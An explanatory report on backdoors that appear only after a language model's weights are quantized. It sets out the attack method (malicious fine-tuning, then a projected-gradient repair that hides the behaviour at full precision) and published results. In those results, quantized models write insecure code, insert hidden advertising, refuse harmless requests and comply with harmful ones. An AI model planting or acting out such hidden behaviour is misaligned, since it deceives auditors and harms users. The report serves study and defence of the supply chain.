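# Backdoors that activate only when a language model's weights are quantized

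## Quantization, backdoors and weight comparison: the background

A quantization-conditioned backdoor is malicious behaviour that is absent from a language model at full precision and appears once someone quantizes the model. Full precision means the 16- or 32-bit format in which developers train a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and usually publish them. Quantization means rounding each weight to one of a small set of allowed values, usually stored in 2 to 8 bits. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and an attacker who can predict these changes can prepare a model that becomes harmful only after rounding. Researchers built the first such attacks on image classifiers, around 2021. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended them to large language models.

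The problem concerns people who run open-weight models on their own hardware. It also concerns auditors who compare a released model's weights with those of the public model it came from, because they must decide which version of the weights to compare.

### Why people quantize models

People quantize models mainly to save memory. A model with nine billion weights takes about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than many consumer graphics cards hold. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B at 9.5 gigabytes in an 8-bit version and 5.7 in a nominally 4-bit one. The smaller file averages about five bits per weight because it keeps some layers at a higher precision and also stores the scales described below.

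Local use of language models developed around this saving. In March 2023, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, with the stated goal of running a 4-bit model on a MacBook (Willison, 2026). His company joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in February 2026.

Quantization usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models on a public test of whether a model calls software tools correctly. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions performed about as well as the 16-bit originals, and the larger model did slightly better at 4 bits on one part of the test. A user who checks only whether the quantized model still works will normally find that it does.

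### Block-wise rounding

Egashira and colleagues describe three common quantizers, LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, as one procedure:

1. Cut the weights into blocks, and in each block find the largest absolute value, m = max |wᵢ|. This is the block's scale.
2. Divide every weight in the block by m, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1.
3. Replace each result with the nearest entry α in a fixed list of allowed values, and store only the position of that entry in the list. This position is the weight's code.
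4. When the model runs, look up α and multiply back: ŵᵢ = m · α.

For example, a block might contain four weights, 0.12, −0.45, 0.27 and 0.60, with a scale of 0.60. The seven allowed values are −1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with codes from −3 to 3. Real blocks are larger, and a 4-bit code can distinguish up to 16 values.

| Weight | Divided by 0.60 | Nearest allowed value | Code | Multiplied back | Shift |
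|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| −0.45 | −0.75 | −2/3 | −2 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| 0.27 | 0.45 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |

Once multiplied back, neighbouring allowed values are one step s apart, here 0.20. No weight moves by more than half a step. The largest weight is unchanged because it set the scale. The weights 0.12 and 0.27 both become 0.20, as would any other value between 0.10 and 0.30, the rounding interval for that code. The last column is the quantization shift, δ = Q(W) − W, where W is the full-precision weights and Q is the quantizer.

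### Three families of quantizer

LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 all round weights directly, as in the example. According to Egashira and colleagues, the three differ only in their lists of allowed values. They need no sample data and no search for a better scale, so a user can download a full-precision model and quantize it during loading. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, 4-bit loading takes a single setting. These methods also leave some weights unrounded.

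A different approach spends some computation on finding a better scale, using nothing but the weights themselves. The k-quants do this. They belong to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and of Ollama, another popular program for running models locally, and they use between 2 and 6 bits per weight. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote the k-quant algorithm down formally, to their knowledge for the first time outside its source code. It works on groups of 256 weights, split into sub-blocks of 16 or 32. For each sub-block it starts from a simple rounding, then repeatedly nudges the scale, rounds again, and solves a small regression. In the typical case the regression looks for the multiplier a and offset b that make this sum as small as possible:

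Σ vᵢ (wᵢ − (a·qᵢ + b))²

Here qᵢ is the code of weight wᵢ, and vᵢ is an importance that depends on the weight's magnitude (wᵢ² in the 2-bit type). Some bit widths have no offset. The algorithm then rounds the multipliers and offsets to save more space, and uses the rounded values to round the weights one last time.

For the block in the table, with equal importances, no offset and the codes held at 1, −2, 1 and 3, the best step is 0.206, compared with 0.200 in direct rounding. This reduces the total squared error by only about 4%. But the step now depends on all four weights instead of just the largest, which makes the outcome much harder for an attacker to calculate in advance.

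GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants use calibration data, a sample of text that whoever quantizes the model runs through it. They are designed to keep the model's internal activations on that sample close to the originals, rather than to keep each weight close, so changing the sample can change the codes produced from the same full-precision weights. These methods can take considerable computing power, so one party usually runs them once and distributes the result.

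GGUF is a file format that holds weights from several kinds of quantizer, so you can't tell from the format alone how a model's weights were rounded. The simplest GGUF types, such as Q8_0, round directly, while k-quants optimise on the weights and I-quants use calibration data.

### Who quantizes, and how often

Users usually apply direct rounding themselves when they load a model, but GGUF files usually come from third parties, who download the full-precision release, convert it and upload the copies. *PRISM* (2026) used GGUF versions of seven well-known models, and six of the seven repositories belonged to accounts other than the model's maker. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, the site held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published 54. Constellation Research quotes the same report as ranking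 Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models on the site. Hugging Face (2026) had written in March that such intermediaries now steer a good part of what typical users can run.

Quantized models are hard to count because Hugging Face has no single flag for them. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, identified them by names and tags containing terms such as "gguf" or "4bit". Available counts are therefore uncertain, but they are large and rising. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues put the number of k-quant models on Hugging Face at over 70,000, and downloads of k-quant models through popular tools at more than 100 million. In May 2026, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, reported 176,000 public GGUF models, which would be 6 or 7% of all public models on the site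 at the time. He put the number of new GGUF models at about 9,200 a month in March and April, up from some 5,100 a month over the preceding winter.

The AI Wire also reports that the number of repositories declaring the GGUF library rose 464% over seven months of 2026. At the monthly rates Delangue gave, the total would have grown by only roughly 40%, so much of the reported rise may come from uploaders labelling their files better.

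Download counts suggest more modest use of quantized models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models derived by quantization account for 4% of Hugging Face downloads, against 21% for supervised fine-tunes. That 4% probably understates how often people run quantized models. A user who quantizes at load time downloads the full-precision files, and Hugging Face can't record the quantization. The total also includes many small models that few people need to quantize. Models under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to the AI Wire's summary. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also notes that downloads don't measure use, since automated test pipelines inflate the count for small models while a large deployment may register as one download. The evidence is enough to call the use of quantized models common, especially for larger models on local hardware, but not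 to put a percentage on it.

### Backdoors and the usual threat model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger occurs. In the classic cases, the trigger is part of the input, such as a keyword in a text or a small patch on an image. Egashira and colleagues use quantization itself as the trigger, so their models need no special input and misbehave once their weights are rounded. Liu and Yan combine the two, so their models misbehave only after quantization and only when the input contains a chosen phrase.

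Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. A quantization-conditioned backdoor requires two measurements, one at full precision, where the attacker wants a rate near zero, and one after quantization. The reliability of the rate depends on the behaviour. Liu and Yan study agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, so a simple program can check whether the model called the wrong tool. For free text, a person or, often, another language model has to judge the output, which adds noise.

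Most of this research shares one threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. As Egashira and colleagues described it in 2024, the attacker can fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new examples) and uploads the full-precision result to a public site. The attacker can study the common quantizers, whose code is open, but cannot alter them. The attacker also cannot control whether a user quantizes the model or which method they use, and so will usually prepare it for several popular quantizers at once. Liu and Yan add that the attacker cannot access the victim's software or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), see the queries, or change the model after publication. Their victim is an ordinary user who may test the full-precision weights before loading them in whatever format suits the hardware.

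For GGUF, Egashira and colleagues add an honest middleman. The attacker publishes full-precision weights, a well-meaning third party converts and re-uploads them, and users download the conversion. The middleman's honesty is no protection, because the conversion works exactly as it should. Anyone who repeated it from the same published weights with the same settings would get the same malicious file and might take the match as reassurance. (A dishonest middleman could tamper with the quantized file directly, and attacks through adapters or altered tools also drop one or another of these restrictions.)

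The attacker also needs people to want the model, so it must score about as well as the original at full precision and stay useful after quantization. Liu and Yan found this to be an obstacle with agents. When they applied earlier methods directly, the malicious tendency survived quantization, but the model could no longer produce valid tool calls, so the surrounding software would have rejected its output before it did any harm.

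### Checks at one precision, use at another

Under this threat model, safety checks fail because testers often check a different artefact from the one users deploy. A developer or reviewer tests the full-precision release, and a user then runs a 4-bit version that neither has tested. Egashira and colleagues argue that current evaluation practice misses much of what quantization does to a model's behaviour, and Liu and Yan want a standard requirement to evaluate the quantized model before deploying an open-weight agent. This argument rests on how the supply chain works rather than on a survey of auditors, and nobody seems to have measured how common the mismatch is. But it is probably not rare, since the figures on GGUF conversions show that thousands of copies come from people who did not build the model, and each copy would need separate testing.

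In a small demonstration, Liu and Yan served one nine-billion-parameter model through two endpoints that loaded byte-identical files from disk and differed only in their quantization setting. The 16-bit endpoint behaved as an ordinary agent, while the NF4 endpoint carried out the attacker's action on every probe. Comparing checksums would not have revealed the backdoor, because checksums confirm that two files are the same, and these files were.

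### The base model and the weight delta

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. If the backdoor also needs a secret phrase, even a test at the right precision will probably miss it. This is one reason to examine the weights directly.

Most people who publish a model have fine-tuned a public one, called the base model, whose weights this report writes as W₀. Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. The weight delta is the difference between two models' weights. For a fine-tuned model with weights W, it is ΔW = W − W₀. Nobody can read billions of weights and see what they do, but subtracting the base leaves only what the uploader changed, which is much less to examine.

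The weight delta is exactly zero in layers the uploader never changed, and its size elsewhere shows where the training was concentrated. Liu and Yan's attacker plants the behaviour with a low-rank update, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, in which ΔW = BA is the product of two thin matrices. The attacker confines this update to some of the layers. Such an update leaves a recognisable pattern in the delta, although the attacker's later training, which hides the behaviour at full precision, adds further changes. The delta shows where and by how much the weights changed, but not whether the change is harmful, and many harmless fine-tunes are low-rank too. The comparison also assumes that the base model is clean.

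And it requires the right files. Liu and Yan note that the user of a third-party agent often holds only the quantized weights, with the full-precision ones either unavailable or untrusted. Subtracting the base from those gives

Q(W) − W₀ = ΔW + δ,

the uploader's edit and the quantization shift added together. In the block worked above, rounding moved the weight 0.12 by 0.08. If fine-tuning had earlier moved that same weight by 0.01, the edit would be one-eighth the size of the shift that now covers it.

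## Why models that round to the same weights can behave differently

Rounding discards a weight's position inside its rounding interval. In the example block above, 0.12 and 0.27 both became 0.20. An attacker can therefore start with a malicious model and move each weight within its interval without changing the quantized model. The attack works if these moves can make the full-precision model behave well.

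### The rounding interval of a weight

A quantizer that picks the nearest allowed value switches from one value to the next at the midpoint between them. Let the allowed values be α₁ < α₂ < … < αₙ and the block's scale m. A weight rounded to αⱼ keeps its code as long as it stays between

m · (αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2  and  m · (αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2.

Egashira and colleagues used this formula in 2024 for LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The lowest and highest allowed values each have only one neighbour, so their intervals end at m · α₁ and m · αₙ. In the example block, m is 0.60, and the weight 0.12 rounds to the allowed value 1/3, whose neighbours are 0 and 2/3. Its interval runs from 0.60 · 1/6 = 0.10 to 0.60 · 1/2 = 0.30. The weight −0.45 can move between −0.50 and −0.30. When the allowed values are evenly spaced, as here, every interval except the two at the ends is one step wide and centred on the quantized value.

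The attacker must leave the block's largest weight at its value in the malicious model, because that weight sets m. If the attacker lowered it from 0.60 to 0.50, the quantizer would divide every weight in the block by 0.50. The weight −0.45 would become −0.90 and round to −1 instead of −2/3, and 0.27 would become 0.54 and round to 2/3 instead of 1/3. The weight 0.12 would keep its code, but that code would now stand for 0.167 instead of 0.20.

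The attacker has to freeze only a small share of the weights. NF4 uses blocks of 64 weights by default, so one weight in 64 is frozen. LLM.int8() treats each row of a weight matrix as a block, and a row in a language model usually holds thousands of weights, so the frozen share is usually even smaller. Because NF4's table contains −1 and 1, the frozen weight keeps its full 16-bit precision, as *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) points out.

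NF4 also has an option called double quantization, which rounds the scales in groups of 256 to save more memory. This makes no difference to the attacker, because if every scale is the same as before, the second rounding gives the same result. The layers that a quantizer leaves unrounded do restrict the attacker, since any change there would carry over into the quantized model. Egashira and colleagues froze those weights too.

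### The quantization-equivalence class

The quantization-equivalence class of a model is the set of all full-precision models that a given quantizer turns into the same quantized model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, write it as

E(W) = {W′ : Q(W′) = Q(W)} = [L₁, U₁] × [L₂, U₂] × … × [L_d, U_d],

where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the ends of the i-th weight's rounding interval and d is the number of weights. This is a box with one dimension per weight, so billions of dimensions for a language model. For block-wise quantizers the product form holds once the largest weight of each block is fixed, which gives the box zero width in those directions.

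The class of models that round to the same weights is a product of intervals, so each weight can take any value in its own interval regardless of the others. In the last training step, called the repair, an attacker can therefore retrain all the movable weights together and move any that leave their intervals back inside. The quantized model, written out at full precision, is also in the class, since its weights round to themselves. So the harmless-looking model that the attacker publishes and the malicious one that users run both belong to this class.

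An attacker can target several quantizers at once by computing a box for each and keeping the weights in the region where all the boxes overlap. Suppose a second quantizer has 13 evenly spaced values, which makes the step 0.10 in the example block. It rounds 0.12 to 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15. The first quantizer's interval ran from 0.10 to 0.30, so the weight can move between 0.10 and 0.15 without changing how either quantizer rounds it. With exact intervals, the overlap always contains at least the malicious model, because each box was built around it. But each added quantizer can shrink the overlap, and the one with the smallest step usually sets most of the limits.

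Outside the shared region, the quantized model's behavior is not guaranteed. Dardini and colleagues prepared a translation model, NLLB-200, to swap friend and foe in military messages after 8-bit quantization. It inverted 84.0% of the relevant terms at 8 bits, 46.3% under NF4 and only 5.1% under FP4. NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits, so the number of bits alone can't explain the difference, but their interval boundaries lie in different places. These figures come from single training runs, so their exact size is uncertain.

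### A neuron with 100 inputs

A single artificial neuron is enough to show how small moves inside the intervals can change behaviour. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds 7. It has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and the step is 0.1. (One further weight of 0.7, whose input is zero, is the largest in the block and fixes the step without affecting the sum.)

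| | Each weight | Sum | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model, full precision | 0.09 | 9 | yes |
| Repaired model, full precision | 0.051 | 5.1 | no |
| Either model, quantized | 0.1 | 10 | yes |

The values 0.09 and 0.051 both lie between 0.05 and 0.15, so both round to 0.1. If firing stands for the malicious behaviour, the repaired model does not show it when tested at full precision, but quantization brings it back.

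Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, and the effect is large only because all the moves go in the same direction. Each repaired weight rises by 0.049, which adds 4.9 to the sum. In an ordinary model, some shifts are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. If the 100 shifts were independent and evenly spread between −0.05 and 0.05, the sum would typically change by only about 0.29. With n inputs and a rounding step of s, coordinated shifts can change the sum by up to n · s/2, while random ones typically change it by about s · √(n/12). The ratio between the two grows with the width of the layer. It is about 17 at 100 inputs and would be nearly 90 at 2,560 inputs, the width of Microsoft's language model Phi-2.

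Real inputs vary in sign and size, and the same weights have to work for many inputs, so an actual attack will have a smaller effect than this maximum. Still, the comparison helps explain why quantization usually does little harm but can do a great deal when an attacker has chosen the weights to exploit it.

### The non-equivalence proposition

Dardini and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their proposition is that a class contains models that compute different functions. The proof is short:

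1. Fix an input, and take one of the model's output scores for it. (A language model computes such a score for every possible next word.)
2. Choose a weight whose rounding interval has positive width and on which this score depends, so that the derivative of the score with respect to the weight is not zero.
3. Move that weight slightly within its interval and leave all the others alone. The score changes.
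4. The models before and after the move round to the same quantized model, yet they give different outputs for the chosen input.

The proposition covers essentially every quantized model, including those that nobody has attacked. Practical quantizers have rounding intervals of positive width, and in any normal network, changing some weight within its interval affects the output.

This result also guarantees less than an attacker needs, because the difference between the models may be tiny. In the neuron above, moving a single weight from 0.09 to 0.051 changes the function by lowering the sum from 9 to 8.961, but the neuron still fires. Dardini and colleagues add that a predicted label flips only when the model's margin, the lead of its top score over the next one, is smaller than the change available inside the class. The neuron's class allows any sum from 5 to 15, so with a threshold of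 7, some members don't fire and an attacker could use one to hide the behaviour. With a threshold of 4, every member would fire, so no repair could succeed.

A useful backdoor needs a full-precision model in the class that behaves well on nearly everything a tester might try, while its quantized version misbehaves but otherwise remains competent. Egashira and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nothing guarantees the intervals are wide enough for such a model to exist, so whether one does has to be tested.

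### What makes the intervals wider

The width of an interval is the scale m multiplied by the distance between two adjacent midpoints in the table of allowed values. With more bits, there are more allowed values and the distances are smaller. LLM.int8() has 255 values spaced evenly, m/127 apart, while NF4 has only 16. On the language model Qwen2.5-3B, Egashira and colleagues measured average interval widths of 0.00068 for LLM.int8() and 0.00701 for NF4, about ten times as wide.

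The difference would be even larger if it depended only on the number of allowed values. A 4-bit table with 15 evenly spaced values has a step of m/7, which is 18 times the 8-bit step of m/127. The measured ratio is probably lower because LLM.int8() sets its scale by the largest weight in a whole row, which tends to exceed the largest in a block of 64. The spacing of NF4's table should also contribute. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced NF4, placed the allowed values so that each would represent an equal share of normally distributed weights. The values are therefore closer together near zero, where such weights are most common, and further apart towards the ends.

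The construction in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (2023) gives an interval of about 0.085 m for weights that round to zero and about 0.22 m for weights that round to 0.72 m. A moderately large weight therefore has about two and a half times as much room to change as one near zero. Most weights get the narrower intervals, especially in larger blocks, where weights cluster more tightly around zero after division by the scale.

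The format of the published weights also limits the attacker's choices. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size. An 8-bit interval around a weight close to the block's maximum may therefore contain only one or two representable numbers, while the interval around a weight a tenth as large contains ten to twenty. Egashira and colleagues ran their 2024 full-precision tests at 32 bits, where this limit hardly matters.

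The other factor is the scale m, which multiplies the width of every interval in the block. If the largest weight doubles, the intervals for all the other weights become twice as wide. Egashira and colleagues appear to have seen this effect in 2024 when they compared Phi-2 with StarCoder-1b, a smaller model built for writing code. Phi-2 has a larger share of high-magnitude weights, and its intervals were almost twice as wide. They had trained both models to write insecure code after quantization, and they measured security as the percentage of code completions in which an automated analyser found no vulnerability. The difference in security between the full-precision and quantized versions was up to 80.1 percentage points for Phi-2 and up to 56.3 for StarCoder-1b.

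Two models provide weak evidence for a rule, and these two differ in many ways besides weight magnitude. Better evidence comes from varying how far the weights of a single model can move without changing their rounded values. Egashira and colleagues did this by preparing attacks for one quantizer at a time and for all three together. The table gives code security at full precision after the repair.

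| Quantizers the attack had to satisfy | StarCoder-1b | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.1 | 78.2 |
| FP4 only | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| NF4 only | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| LLM.int8() only | 84.0 | 98.6 |
| All three | 79.8 | 98.0 |

For a given quantizer, the quantized model is identical whether the attack targets that quantizer alone or all three, so any difference comes from the repair. On StarCoder-1b, the repair worked better when the intervals were wider. On Phi-2, the width made almost no difference, presumably because even the narrowest intervals were wide enough. Widening the intervals thus seems to help until they are wide enough for the repair, and to add little after that. The Qwen2.5-3B results from 2025 are consistent with this. The repair raised security from the original 69.3 to 87.9 within the LLM.int8() intervals and to 82.6 within the NF4 intervals, although the NF4 intervals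 were ten times as wide. Both repaired models were still more secure than the original when the intervals were only about a third or a quarter as wide.

Egashira and colleagues suggested in 2024 that training models to keep their weights small might make them harder to attack. Small weights would narrow the intervals an attacker starts with, but they are weak protection because the attacker can enlarge some of them. If the largest weight in the example block were 3.00 instead of 0.60, the step would be 1.00, and the other three weights would all round to zero. *Widening the Gap* uses this effect in an attack that inserts very large weights into chosen blocks, so that the other weights in each block predictably round to zero. The attack also works on AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's I-quants.

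### How small a change can alter an output

The width of the intervals limits how far the weights can move. How far they need to move is a separate matter, which Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, have worked out for some cases. For changes confined to one layer, they derive the smallest change that produces a chosen output:

ΔW* = D · R⁺

The columns of R are the layer's inputs for the examples, and R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, a generalised form of the matrix inverse. D is the change in the layer's output that makes the later layers produce the desired result. For a single example, the size of ΔW* (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the length of D divided by the length of the layer's input. A layer with large inputs therefore needs only a small change in its weights.

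In the repaired neuron, the sum is 5.1 and has to rise by 1.9 to reach the threshold. A list of 100 ones has length √100 = 10, so the smallest change to the weights that achieves this has size 1.9/10 = 0.19, or 0.019 on every weight. Rounding adds 0.049 to every weight, a change of size 0.49 in the direction that raises the sum most. The random shifts considered earlier also exceed the minimum, with a size of about 0.29, but they would normally leave the neuron inactive because most of the change is in directions that don't affect the sum.

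The formula assumes that the later layers can be inverted near the current point, so one can work back from a desired output to the layer output that would produce it. Evans and Tanner tested it on a small five-layer network by training one layer at a time to flip a prediction with as little change as possible. In the fourth layer, the smallest successful change had size 0.110, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.104, and no successful change in any layer was below the minimum. They also show that spreading a change over more layers can never raise the minimum total. This favours the attacker, since quantization changes nearly all layers at once.

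For networks that don't meet the assumption, Evans and Tanner give a looser bound. A change Δθ in the weights can alter the predicted class only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

where γ is the margin, ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change over all weights together, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much the outputs can move per unit of change in the weights. Any change smaller than γ/(√2 · L) is safe for that input.

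Evans and Tanner tried the bound on an image classifier with a backdoor that pruning activates. Pruning sets a model's smallest weights to zero and, like quantization, is a routine way to compress a model. For one image the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so changes smaller than about 0.0032 were safe. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of 0.0020, and the prediction held, consistent with the bound. The prediction flipped only at 17%, when the change had reached 0.0914, nearly 30 times the safe size. The bound was correct here but very cautious. It also covers only one image at a time, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of L, which is estimated at the model's current weights.

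The exact formula doesn't strictly apply to language models, so for Phi-2 Evans and Tanner used a linear approximation of the later layers. They considered low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with one of lower rank. The approximation suggested that the rank of Phi-2's matrices could be reduced from 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on the samples tested, while the conservative bound only allowed a reduction to about 2,100. Later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones. Evans and Tanner treat the approximation as a measure of sensitivity rather than a guarantee that outputs won't change.

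A bound of this kind is unlikely to certify a whole language model under quantization. If the weights of Qwen2.5-3B are spread evenly within their LLM.int8() intervals, the average width of 0.00068 implies a total quantization shift of about 10 across roughly three billion weights. With a margin of 2.55, the bound would guarantee an unchanged prediction only if L were below about 0.18, roughly three thousand times smaller than in the image classifier. Nobody seems to have measured L for this model, but even 8-bit rounding, the gentlest of the common methods, probably moves the weights much further than the bound allows.

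## How the hidden behaviour is planted, and what experiments found

A repair is not guaranteed to succeed, so researchers have had to test the attack by training models. They began with image classifiers and moved on to language models that write code, answer questions, translate and call software tools.

### Training both versions at once

Quantization alone does little to an ordinary backdoor. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, planted a conventional one in 40 image classifiers, so that a white square in the corner of a picture made the classifier choose the attacker's class. Quantization changed the attack success rate by only about 10 percentage points on average. To get a larger difference, they turned to quantization-aware training, in which developers simulate rounding during training so that the model learns to tolerate it. Hong and colleagues used the same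 simulation to make the model respond badly to rounding. Leaving aside a sum over several bit widths, their training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ₁ · ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ₂ · ℓ(f_Q(x′), t)

Here ℓ is the usual classification error, f is the full-precision model and f_Q is its quantized version. x is an ordinary image with the correct label y, x′ is the same image with the white square, and t is the attacker's class. The first two terms train the full-precision model to label images correctly with or without the square, and the third trains the quantized model to output t whenever the square appears. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The table gives the percentage of images with the square that were classified as the attacker's class.

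| Image set | Network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 11.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 22.1 | 94.2 | 98.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4 | 96.8 | 97.1 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the attack's success rate rose from between 0.4% and 22% at full precision to between 94% and 100% after quantization. CIFAR10 has ten classes, so about a tenth of its images already belong to the attacker's target class, and a success rate near 10% probably means no backdoor. The exception is VGG16 on CIFAR10, where the backdoor showed partly at full precision, hardly changed at 8 bits and appeared fully only at 4 bits.

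The same approach can also destroy a quantized model's accuracy. One attacked ResNet18 classifier correctly labelled 93.2% of CIFAR10 images at full precision but only 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. An unattacked classifier lost no accuracy at 8 bits.

### Splitting the attack into two stages

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, also tried to meet both goals in a single training run and called the result extremely unstable and ineffective. This is likely because training adjusts the same weights for both goals, while the quantized model changes abruptly when a weight crosses from one rounding interval into the next. The VGG16 result at 8 bits fits this criticism, but the other rows of the table show that joint training can work.

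Ma and colleagues pursued the goals in two stages. They first trained a classifier with an ordinary backdoor, which its quantized version inherited. Then they retrained the full-precision model to label images with the trigger correctly, while a penalty kept the quantized weights and the quantization scales close to those from the first stage. With the penalty alone, small changes accumulated until the quantized backdoor weakened, so they also used projected gradient descent to cap how far each weight and scale could move.

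The attack targeted two toolkits for putting models on phones and small devices, Google's TensorFlow Lite and Facebook's PyTorch Mobile. After conversion to 8-bit integers, the attack success rate was close to 100% across three network designs and three image sets. The trigger had no effect on the full-precision classifiers, and four published detectors found no backdoor in them. Google's team confirmed to the researchers that no adjustment to TensorFlow Lite would solve the problem, because it comes from the general design of post-training quantization.

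### The three-step method for language models

Egashira and colleagues brought the two-stage idea to language models in 2024. They put an exact calculation between the two rounds of training, which makes three steps:

1. Injection: fine-tune a normal model on examples of the malicious behaviour, usually alongside ordinary examples that preserve its abilities. The resulting model misbehaves both at full precision and after quantization.
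2. Intervals: compute the rounding interval of every weight in this malicious model. For several quantizers, take the overlap.
3. Repair: train the full-precision model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its interval.

The repair uses projected gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. The projected version adds a check after every update, and any weight that has left its interval goes back to the nearest end of it. For a weight w with an interval from L to U, one update is

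w ← min(U, max(L, w − η · g))

where g is the derivative of the error with respect to w, and η controls the size of the update. In the example block from earlier, the weight 0.12 had an interval from 0.10 to 0.30. If an update would lower it to 0.07, projection puts it at 0.10. If an update would raise it to 0.16, projection leaves it there. Some weights end up stuck at their limits, and the repair has to achieve the rest of the change with the others.

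The repair never changes the codes, so the final quantized model is identical to the one that existed after the injection. The repair therefore affects only how well the behaviour is hidden in the full-precision model.

To test whether the projection was necessary, Egashira and colleagues repaired StarCoder-1b with and without it. They measured how much more secure the model's code was at full precision than in each of the three quantized versions, and reported the smallest gap. The gap was 53.2 percentage points with the projection and −3.6 without it. The negative figure means at least one quantized version wrote slightly more secure code than the full-precision model. Unconstrained retraining therefore removes the hidden behaviour from the quantized model as well as the full-precision one, so the attack needs the projection.

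The projection added 18 minutes to a repair that otherwise took 66 minutes. Also adding Ma and colleagues' penalty raised the gap to 56.9 points, but the repair took more than 41 hours, so Egashira and colleagues left the penalty out. Dong, Li and Guo (2025) later ran a similar comparison on a small chat model in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*. After 8-bit quantization, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests if the repair had been constrained, and with none otherwise.

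### Insecure code, advertisements and refusals

Egashira and colleagues tried three kinds of misbehaviour in 2024. The quantized model either writes code with security holes, mentions McDonald's in its answers as a stand-in for covert advertising, or refuses harmless requests with plausible-sounding reasons. Each attack had to work under LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4 at once. All figures in the table are percentages.

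| Measure and model | Original | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Secure code, StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Answers with "McDonald's", Gemma-2b | 0 | 0.13 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 65.9 |
| Answers with "McDonald's", Phi-2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| Refusals, Gemma-2b | 0.20 | 0.73 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 30.5 |
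| Refusals, Phi-2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

At full precision, the attacked models were nearly indistinguishable from the originals on these measures. The researchers tested advertising and refusals on 1,500 instructions, so 0.13% is two answers. The attacked StarCoder-3b wrote safer code than the original, which might attract users who care about security. The insecure-code result covers only four kinds of Python vulnerability, and the same four were used in the attack and the test.

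The attacks also differ a lot in strength. Nearly all the relevant code from the quantized StarCoder-3b was insecure, while the quantized Gemma-2b refused at most two requests in five. Since the injection determines the quantized behaviour, the weaker results point to a weak injection rather than too little room inside the intervals.

Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft chat model, had undergone safety training, but this did not protect it from the attack. The attacked model mentioned McDonald's in 0.27% of its answers at full precision and in 72.3% when quantized with LLM.int8(). This is perhaps unsurprising, because safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the attack only made it mention a restaurant.

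### Undoing a model's refusal of harmful requests

Dong and colleagues designed an attack on safety training, Q-Misalign, and tested it on three chat models with 1.8 to 7 billion weights. After the repair, the models complied with at most 6% of harmful requests at full precision, but with 90% to 97% after quantization. Compliance stayed at 95% or more even when a system prompt asked for safe behaviour and gave examples of good answers. The attack on each model worked against only one quantizer, whereas the 2024 attacks covered three.

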